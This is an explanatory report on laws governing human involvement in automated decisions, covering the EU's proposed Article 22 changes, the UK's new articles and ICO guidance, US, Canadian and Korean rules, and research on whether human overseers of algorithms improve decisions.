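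### The proposed amendment

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. This proposal is separate from the amending law that delayed Article 14 of the AI Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of the circumstances in which they are permitted, and would let a controller treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

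The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The three grounds for automation would remain, but a list of permitted uses gives a controller more room to argue that its own case qualifies. Courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and in SCHUFA the Court of Justice relied on the rule's protective purpose.

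The change to contractual necessity would have a more immediate effect. In the example, the bank employed a clerk who could read the files, so it struggled to show that it needed automation. Under the Commission's text, her availability would no longer count against it. The bank could stop pretending that she decides and openly automate its refusals, while offering a human review to anyone who asks.

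This would remove one reason for keeping token reviewers, and it might direct the clerk's time towards the applicants who have evidence to offer. But it would help only those who ask for a review. If 20 of the 490 rejected applicants asked, nobody would look at the other 470 files, and the people least likely to ask may be those with the least time, confidence or knowledge of their rights.

The data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, gave their joint opinion on 11 February 2026. *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB's press release on the opinion, lists Article 22 among the changes that need "fine-tuning" rather than those raising significant concerns. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the two bodies wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, with limited exceptions, and to clarify when automation is necessary for a contract.

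The Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved in the same direction. Its first draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April the Council's presidency had brought back an amendment, but it kept the prohibition and the existing wording of the three exceptions. The presidency's explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), shows that the presidency moved the disputed point about contracts into a recital. Under that recital, automation would not have to be the only possible way of making the decision.

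The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this recital and added that a controller should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. Because the comparison is only between automated solutions, a controller would not have to prefer a human decision for being less intrusive. On contracts, the Council's draft therefore gave the Commission much of what it wanted. However, a recital has less legal force than an article, and a court could still interpret "necessary" strictly.

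The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but the German objections it describes concerned cookies. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) concentrates on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. Automated decisions do not seem to have been a main point of contention by then. The June draft is the clearest indication of how the governments want to treat them, though the wording could have changed by October.

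Throughout these drafts, the argument over Article 22 has been about when a controller may automate a decision. The drafts leave the guidelines and the courts to settle the older question of how much a human must do. The UK has instead replaced its version of the article with a statutory test of meaningful human involvement.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. It can begin negotiating a final text with the Council only after that. Until a new law applies, a bank that relies on contractual necessity to automate its refusals will still have to explain why its clerk could not have read the files.

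## Rules on human involvement in the UK, North America and Korea

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so until recently it had the same Article 22 and the same argument over the word "solely". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. California, Colorado, New York City, Canada and South Korea have their own rules about the human's part in a decision. These rules differ in how much they require of that person and in how much an organisation gains by appointing someone who does very little.

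### The UK's four articles

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The definition changes little in substance, because European regulators had read "solely" in much the same way for years, but a bank can no longer argue that a clerk's signature is enough under the literal meaning of the word.

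The bigger change is that the new articles allow most decisions that an organisation admits are solely automated, provided the controller tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". With those safeguards, the bank could now openly automate its refusals and would not have to defend its clerk's review of the files.

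Two restrictions remain. A controller can automate a significant decision that uses sensitive data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A controller also cannot automate a significant decision if its legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved purpose for which it does not have to weigh the effect on the people concerned.

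Article 22D lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power against token review, for example by declaring that approving a fraud flag without opening the file does not count. A minister could also declare that a hurried check does count, and Article 22D contains no criteria for deciding what counts.

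The Act sets a much lower threshold of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an analyst could reject it, even if the analyst never used that option. Parliament used "opportunity" for the intelligence services and "meaningful human involvement" for everyone else in the same section of the Act, so Article 22A presumably requires more than a chance to object.

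### What the draft guidance expects of a reviewer

The Act does not define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of draft guidance issued on 31 March 2026, gives five criteria (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
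- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. At least for the UK regulator, when the officer reads 99 files and approves the hundredth flag unread, the hundredth decision is solely automated, however careful she was with the others. The organisation should also record how the human took part, which would give the claimant in the hundredth case some evidence.

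The guidance excludes several other things that an organisation might count as human involvement. Designing the system doesn't qualify, because the designers finish their work long before anyone applies the system to a particular person. Entering the data for the system to assess doesn't qualify either. A review after the organisation has applied the decision is too late to count, although it may be one of the safeguards that the law then requires.

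One of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement is less demanding than its criteria. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO does not specify what she checks. Her involvement is probably meaningful if she considers whether the clock was faulty or the employee had permission to arrive late. If she only confirms that the system recorded the required number of late arrivals, she has just repeated the system's count.

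The guidance also excludes some automatic rejections. In the ICO's view, a system that applies a simple rule that a human set, without evaluating the person, makes no decision of its own. An employer can therefore automatically reject applicants who answer that they have no right to work in the UK. This is reasonable for a legal requirement, but employers also use such questions for qualifications and skills that they have chosen to require. An applicant who misreads one of these questions gets neither a reviewer nor the safeguards.

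The final guidance had not appeared by mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and that summer its list of guidance in development gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

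A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is further off. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO was still gathering evidence for the code that month and that it takes statutory codes into account when enforcing the law. The code will therefore matter more than the guidance to an employer deciding how much review to pay for.

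### Hiring managers and the red candidates

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on hiring, on the day it issued the draft guidance. The report draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who talked to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding is that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions.

Most of these employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. The tools scored each candidate's suitability, and hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and manually chose who went forward. But *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, describes frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores,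 but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

One manager can therefore make both human and automated decisions in the same afternoon. If she reads 20 green applications and rejects 60 red ones at a glance, she uses her judgement only on the candidates who were already doing well, although the others might need it more. The case study is also evidence against the first two positions on automation bias, because this manager had been trained to look at everyone and had the answers in front of her.

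The ICO's *Key findings* describes a tension between using tools to hire efficiently and having a human consider every candidate at every stage. In one of its examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work, to read them all. A manager with that workload may follow a tool's scores even if she distrusts them, so she does not necessarily have automation bias. Her rejections are solely automated whether or not she trusts the scores.

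Rejected candidates are worse off when employers wrongly think a human is making the decision. These employers had not put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices did not properly tell candidates about the automation. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO calls a good basis to build on.

The report was not an audit, and it did not examine what happened to candidates. Employers who volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator may well be more careful than others. The evidence also comes from before the new articles took effect, when an employer that admitted to automating its rejections needed one of the old exceptions. Employers may now have less reason to insist that a human decides. The ICO tells them either to give every candidate a real review or to apply the safeguards.

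Official statistics probably contain the same mistake. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% among large firms. It notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" and infers that true use is low because humans remain involved. The recruitment findings suggest instead that some of these organisations have misclassified their systems. The assessment also cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight, but the employers in the recruitment report might have given similar answers.

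### California's human reviewer

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), has issued rules that cover "automated decisionmaking technology". The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to that technology.

A tool is covered if it replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). A business whose reviewer does not meet these conditions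 must notify people before using the tool, give them access to information about it, let them opt out (with some exceptions), and carry out a risk assessment.

An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. In the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects public comments and the agency's replies, some commenters worried about automation bias objected to the narrower wording. They argued that it treats a process with the bare minimum of human involvement as free from risk, and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority.

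The CPPA refused to change the text, saying that the duty to analyse the output already requires a reviewer to devote the necessary time and resources to it. On this reading, a reviewer with 40 seconds per file would not meet the second condition. A court might give an agency's answer to a comment less weight than the regulation itself. The CPPA also refused a request to loosen the requirement so that a reviewer would only need to be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without reviewing each result. It confirmed, however, that the reviewer does not have to examine "all" information.

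California's rules also provide for human review after a decision. For some decisions, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. This reviewer, too, must understand the output and have authority to change the decision, as Lowenstein Sandler explains. For someone refused a loan, an appeal may be more useful than an opt-out, since the reviewer can look at a specific mistake.

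### Canada, South Korea and Colorado

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements for human involvement on how much harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board first issued the directive in 2019, and it applies to federal departments. A department answers a questionnaire about its system and receives an impact level from I to IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, where the effects are minor or likely to be reversible. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

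The Directive puts human effort where errors matter most, whereas the UK and California tests depend mainly on whether a human took part. It also covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid it by adding an official. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and the wording "the final decision must be made by a human" can cover a click as well as a careful assessment. At the two higher levels, staff must complete training in the system, which helps but does not ensure that anyone reads the file.

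South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's AI Act. Companies that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, must arrange for people to manage and supervise the system. High-impact areas include hiring, loans, healthcare and some public services. The Act does not specify what the supervisor must know or be able to change, and it does not require a human to consider each case. Korea's data protection law separately gives people rights to refuse certain fully automated decisions or seek an explanation of them, so the argument over what counts as "fully" automated can arise there too.

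| | What the human must know | What power the human needs | If the human's part falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (draft guidance) | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | The decision is solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | Authority to make or change the decision | The duties on notice, access and opting out apply |
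| Canada (levels III and IV) | The content of the required training | The final decision | The department breaches government policy |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Not specified | Management and supervision, not further defined | The government can order a correction and fine a company that ignores the order |

In May 2026, before Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had taken effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 Act, which had been postponed to 30 June 2026, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, including systems that only assisted a human. It would have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. The new law drops many of the earlier Act's risk management requirements but keeps a right to request meaningful human review after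 an adverse decision.

### Adding a reviewer to leave the rules

Every rule that stops applying when a human takes part gives organisations an incentive to provide as little human involvement as they can, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Lawyers already present California's definition to clients in these terms. The National Law Review describes a "human involvement" exception that lets a business avoid "burdensome compliance activities". This advice is proper if the human review is real, but a business may appoint someone just to click "approve" and then treat its tool as unregulated.

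Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers using certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, but the city's implementing rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer whose recruiters supposedly give the score and the CV equal weight can therefore decide that it doesn't need an audit.

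For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit, but this does not mean that the others broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that the law did not cover their tools because recruiters were involved. Employers make that decision themselves and do not have to publish it, so the researchers could not tell whether an employer that had published nothing was complying with the law or evading it, a situation they called "null compliance".

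The study shows that the law makes avoidance easy to hide, but not how many employers added a nominal reviewer to avoid it. Some commenters on California's rules told the CPPA that businesses had used minimal human involvement to circumvent the New York law and would do the same in California. They wanted the rules to cover tools that assist human decisions.

The CPPA answered that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". It called its definition a performance-based standard, meaning that whether the rules apply depends on what the reviewer actually does, regardless of the business's written policies. The UK regulator, the ICO, similarly looks for real influence over each candidate's result. The manager who glanced at the red candidates did not exercise that influence, even though she made every click.

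These answers make nominal review unlawful, which the New York rules do not clearly do, but the organisation still makes the first judgement about whether its review is more than nominal. Under a broader threshold, like Canada's, it has much less to gain from getting that judgement wrong, but the rule also covers much more software. Businesses complained to the CPPA that even its narrower definition could cover inventory systems and tools that determine eligibility for routine bonuses. That complaint would be more justified against a rule covering everything that assists a human.

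Employers also have less incentive to use a token reviewer if admitting that a decision is automated costs them less. According to the National Law Review, reviewing outputs in California will probably fall to relatively "high-up" people, because the reviewer needs authority to change the decision. An employer with thousands of applicants might spend less on sending notices and handling opt-outs than on having senior staff read every file. The UK's lighter conditions for automation may also reduce the cost of admitting to it. But a token reviewer still costs less than either real review or following the rules for automated decisions, as long as nobody checks.

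## The case against relying on human overseers

Even if a regulator caught every token reviewer, the genuine reviewers might not improve decisions. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that they mostly do not, and that laws which assume they do cause harm. The paper is the fullest statement of the fourth position on automation bias, which is that the law should stop treating human overseers as the main safeguard.

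### Forty-one policies

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk tools, including *Loomis*. He looked for recent legislation and for material on two controversial kinds of tool, so the counts don't represent law worldwide. He defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result.

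Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that most high-stakes government algorithms already leave the final decision to a person, so these laws do not cover many of the systems that people protest.

Another fourteen rely on human discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses an algorithm to help staff choose which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county told the public to expect few, if any, unintended harms, because its staff were willing to use their own discretion. Green disputes this reasoning, citing experiments and court data in which people tend to override algorithms at the wrong times.

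The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" involvement. Green reads them as requiring that the overseer be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Most overseers in high-stakes settings can already disagree, but his evidence suggests they do it badly. Explanations are the usual remedy for poor understanding, but they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, even when the explanation has nothing to do with how the algorithm works. Weighing all the information is also difficult, because people who see a risk score tend to give risk more weight than their other concerns, without noticing the change.

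### How an overseer can protect a bad system

Second, Green claims that oversight makes matters worse by making poor algorithms acceptable. In *Loomis*, the court approved COMPAS despite doubts about it because judges could disregard the score, and then upheld the sentence because the score had made no difference. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence and has to be good enough for that purpose if it does. He thinks the court should have decided whether COMPAS was good enough before letting judges see its scores.

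The Austrian employment service similarly praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics attacked the system, it described the result as only a "second opinion" for counsellors to review. An agency that argues this way can blame its staff for bad outcomes while still crediting the algorithm for good ones.

The officials in these examples used oversight to defend a system, but they might have kept it even if oversight had been unavailable, so this claim has less evidence than the first. Green also argues that even perfect overseers would legitimise unjust systems, because a police force that removed every false facial recognition match would be harder to oppose. This will persuade people who already think the police should not use facial recognition at all, but others may regard fewer false matches as a success.

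### Making the agency justify the algorithm

Green wants "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. He does not want algorithms to run without people.

The agency first writes a report. Green would ban some uses outright, and suggests facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and on openness about the code and data. The standard is higher where errors do more damage.

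| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People mostly or entirely decide, using the algorithm only as far as research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People mostly or entirely decide, using the algorithm only as far as research shows a benefit |

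If people will work with the algorithm, the report must include evidence that the combination works. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public to find problems, then laboratory tests with practitioners, then monitoring once the system is in use. A benefits agency might give officers old files flagged by the software, with some of the flags wrong, and compare their decisions with those of officers working without it. If the officers with the software wrongly suspend more people, the agency has no case for adopting it. This experiment tests whether anyone should oversee the software in that way, whereas the retailer tested whether its recruiter was fit to oversee a tool.

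The agency then has to publish the report and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 departments have needed approval for surveillance technology from the city council, which decides after discussion at a public meeting. US state and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure, in which they publish a proposed rule and have to answer the public's comments.

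Others have wanted the AI Act to require evidence of this kind. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The self-driving car that hit her had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it does not expressly require anyone to test whether overseers catch mistakes.

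### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, who co-wrote the study of automation bias in the AI Act with Hannah Ruschemeier, largely accepts Green's demand for justification and adds checks on the overseers themselves. He models his approach on democracy, which earns trust partly by distrusting officials and making them face elections, courts and rival institutions. Applied to AI, this "institutionalised distrust", as Laux calls it, assumes that overseers may lack the skill for the job or have reasons to do it badly, such as boredom, haste or an auditor's wish to be hired again.

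Besides justification, Laux proposes having groups make some decisions, rotating auditors, preventing any oversight body from having a monopoly, letting people appeal, and telling the public how well oversight performs. Some of these measures conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture but knows each system less well.

Laux is also sceptical of the two-person rule for biometric matches in Article 14(5). Two people are almost always too few to gain much accuracy from pooling their judgements, so he would add a third. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority will be correct about 90% of the time. Automation bias threatens that independence because all three see the same match on the same screen, and the extra votes add nothing if they all defer to it.

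### Giving the human a defined job

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a different mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", which lawmakers fall into when they assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The name comes from lists engineers once drew up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". People deal with strange debris on the road better than self-driving software does, for instance, but not if they get control just before they hit it. American safety regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before impact.

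Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a law might want the human to fill. The person might correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or answer for the result. The person might also serve as proof that somebody did something, slow the system down, keep a job, or help users deal with the system. These roles require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains it must understand the system but may not need any power over it. If a law does not specify the role, nobody can judge whether the human is filling it.

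They would then regulate people, machine and organisation together, as American railway rules do. Designers of automatic train control have to warn operators in good time, explain what the system has done, and show urgent information in the centre of the operator's view. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. A benefits agency could record its assumption that officers read every flagged file, then check how long the files stay open.

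The comparison with railways has limits, some of which Crootof and colleagues acknowledge. Failures in industries like rail can kill people, which justifies expensive regulation by expert agencies. A train crash is also hard to miss, whereas a claimant who wrongly loses her benefits may give up without challenging the decision.

### Where the three proposals part

Green, Laux, and Crootof and colleagues all argue that appointing a capable overseer is not enough, and they all consider the organisation as well. They differ on whether the decision to use the algorithm should itself face legal scrutiny. Green's procedure can end in a refusal to allow its use. Laux also wants that decision justified, but most of his measures govern the people who oversee a system already in use. Crootof and colleagues take no side, partly because they disagree with one another about how well humans and algorithms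 decide.

They also measure success differently. Green asks whether the human and the algorithm together make better decisions. Laux replies that people agree more easily on what counts as a safe outcome than on what counts as a fair one, so a written justification may create an illusion of certainty. Crootof and colleagues describe several possible roles for the human that have little to do with accuracy. Researchers can count wrongful suspensions in an experiment, but that won't tell them how much it matters that nobody read the claimant's letter.

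### Whether a poor overseer is better than none

The most striking figures in favour of overseers come from Michigan. Its unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap, but it is hard to believe that it didn't help.

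The figures also support Green, because no agency should be content with 44 false accusations in every 100. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That was surely an improvement on MIDAS alone, but it is the remedy Green warns about, because it does not settle whether the agency should have been using MIDAS at all.

A poor record of overrides does not prove that the overrides do harm. Suppose an officer rejects 50 overpayment flags, of which 20 were wrong and 30 were right. If Green's evidence measured only accuracy, it would count against her. But wrongly suspending payments can do more damage than missing an overpayment, so she may have prevented more harm than she caused.

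Human overseers might perform better under better conditions. Green himself mentions promising experiments in which people commit to a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, and an evaluation in Allegheny County which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports a more selective approach, arguing that different set-ups can achieve different things, that many failures are outside the human's control, and that the law should recognise these differences. If so, it is unsafe to either dismiss or trust human overseers in general.

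Green doubts that training and design can solve the problem completely, for a reason that psychologists have discussed since the 1980s. Agencies buy algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions. This argument is persuasive when staff and software work from the same information, but much less so when, for example, an officer has a letter that was not in the software's data. However good the software became at analysing tax records, it would still lack the information in the letter. Overseers therefore seem most worth keeping where they can obtain information that the system lacks.

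The loss of skill that worried the European Parliament also complicates Green's tests, because officers who learned the job by hand may do well in a trial before launch, while those who join five years later may not. The World Economic Forum, in *The oversight paradox* (2026), wants to preserve people's skill and judgement through practice. An agency could have officers decide some files without the software. It would also need to keep testing their accuracy, because counting overrides would not reveal a decline in skill.

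### The cost of demanding evidence

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers want a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works in fields such as health care, transport and public administration. On this view, Green's procedure adds another obstacle. If an accurate system waits a year for approval, officials will keep making their own mistakes during that year.

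Green also applies the burden of proof unevenly. Unless the decision is routine and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would have people decide by default, without having to show that they decide well. He points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. That is true, but those reforms may do little for someone whose case the algorithm would have got right.

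Still, the proposal allows more automation than its title suggests. Green would let an algorithm decide with little or no human involvement when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much involvement could make decisions worse. Lobel and Green could probably agree on automatic renewal of routine permits. The cost of evidence matters more in the mixed cases, especially for small agencies. A town with six officers cannot afford the kind of trial that a national benefits office could run with its own officers. The provider could run one large trial for all its customers, but Green notes that responses to algorithms depend on local details, so each customer would still have to check its own results.

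Public approval has weaknesses too. A council may approve a harsh system because the people it harms are unpopular, and its vote would then give the system the legitimacy that Green does not want overseers to provide. Green's criticism of overseers also applies to private companies, but he designed his remedy for government. Banks and retailers have no obvious equivalent to a council vote, so a regulator would have to take the council's place in hiring and credit.

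### A human decision for its own sake

Some defenders of oversight appeal to dignity rather than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument. In the strong version, a decision by a human is more respectful simply because a human made it. In the weak version, the human matters because of what she does, such as listening to the claimant, considering unusual circumstances or responding to a challenge.

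Error rates alone cannot refute arguments for human oversight that do not depend on accuracy. Crootof and colleagues suggest that dignity and the need for reasons might justify keeping judges at the centre of sentencing, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than they do. They do not see the same justification when an automated defence system shoots down a missile. But the law professor Tal Zarsky, whom they cite, calls this view of dignity "neo-Luddite". A false accusation of fraud is also an indignity, and someone whom MIDAS wrongly accused might have felt more respected if an accurate machine had decided their case.

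Even when a flag is right, automation bias can keep an overseer from considering the claimant's case. The argument from dignity therefore requires an overseer who pays attention, but not one who is always correct. This standard is lower than Green's and closer to the GDPR test.

Human involvement can easily give a decision a false appearance of legitimacy. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They infer that a human could make a decision appear more legitimate even if her explanation of it were inaccurate. An agency could reassure claimants with a sympathetic official who has no influence on the result.

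Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) combine several of these reasons in *Better together?*, a defence of human oversight. They argue that overseers can promote fairness by correcting bias, giving the law someone to hold responsible, and bringing empathy to a decision. They concede that overseers may rely too much on AI, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also find that the AI Act only partly supports these aims, in part because it lacks provisions, much like those the critics want, on oversight by the organisation and on how long human oversight should last.

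Their example of empathy is a teacher who notices that a student keeps failing, talks to the student, and learns of an undiagnosed condition or siblings who need care. The teacher can then extend a deadline or change the test format. The example is convincing because the teacher has a conversation, which few overseers do; nobody at Uber spoke to the drivers before closing their accounts. Green could accept this and reply that a decision that depends on such a conversation needs a great deal of discretion, so the teacher should make it, and the school should have to show that an algorithm's score would help.

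## Do public officials defer to algorithms?

Article 14 of the AI Act targets over-reliance, but a benefits officer using fraud-detection software might instead ignore most of its flags, or follow them for some kinds of claimant and question them for others. Researchers have looked for all three patterns in experiments and in court and agency records, and wholesale deference has been the hardest to find among officials.

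### Trusting machines and following bad advice

Suppose the software flags 100 claimants whose files show they did nothing wrong, and officers suspend benefits for 60 of them. A human investigator then sends the same officers 100 equally wrong recommendations, and they follow 60 of those too. A study comparing the two would report no automation bias, because the officers trust the software no more than they trust a colleague, even though 60 people lost their benefits when an officer followed a flag that the file contradicted.

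A special rule for automated outputs makes sense if officials trust machines more than people. But if officials follow any confident advice, an agency could replace its software with an equally unreliable consultant and the rule would no longer apply. Legislatures should therefore care which of these tendencies a study measured.

Selective adherence, a different problem, means following algorithmic advice more readily when it matches one's existing stereotypes. An officer who thinks migrants are likely to cheat might suspend a migrant's payments based on a flag alone, but check the file when the software flags someone who reminds her of her neighbours.

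Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both problems in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 members of the public considered a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside contradictory evidence. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

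The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person, so participants were probably applying an ordinary prejudice to the algorithm's advice as well.

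The third experiment is the most relevant to the law, because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The civil servants neither gave the algorithm extra trust nor showed selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

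That may be right, but the experiment included no civil servants who were unaware of the scandal, so it cannot separate the scandal's effect from other explanations. Civil servants may always have been more careful than the public, or they may have guessed the purpose of a survey about ethnicity. All three experiments also compared two sources of advice, so they show whether the source mattered but not how much either kind of advice changed what people would have decided alone.

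### Recruiters and lenders with a biased assistant

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, included a group that decided alone. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for the study, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a five-minute adding task or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well an applicant they chose had performed.

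Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italians. In the Commission's own summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

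Yet hardly anyone deferred to the AI in the way Article 14 describes. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, or under-reliance, rather than automation bias. Their results show that an overseer can ignore a system most of the time and still let some of its discrimination through, because a small influence on each decision adds up over thousands of applicants.

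Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences, and followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched them. This would be selective adherence, but their figures support a weaker claim. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as in the group that decided alone. They brought their biases to the task, and the AI does not seem to have strengthened them. Without the group that decided alone, it would have been easy to attribute the effect of these biases to the combination of human and AI.

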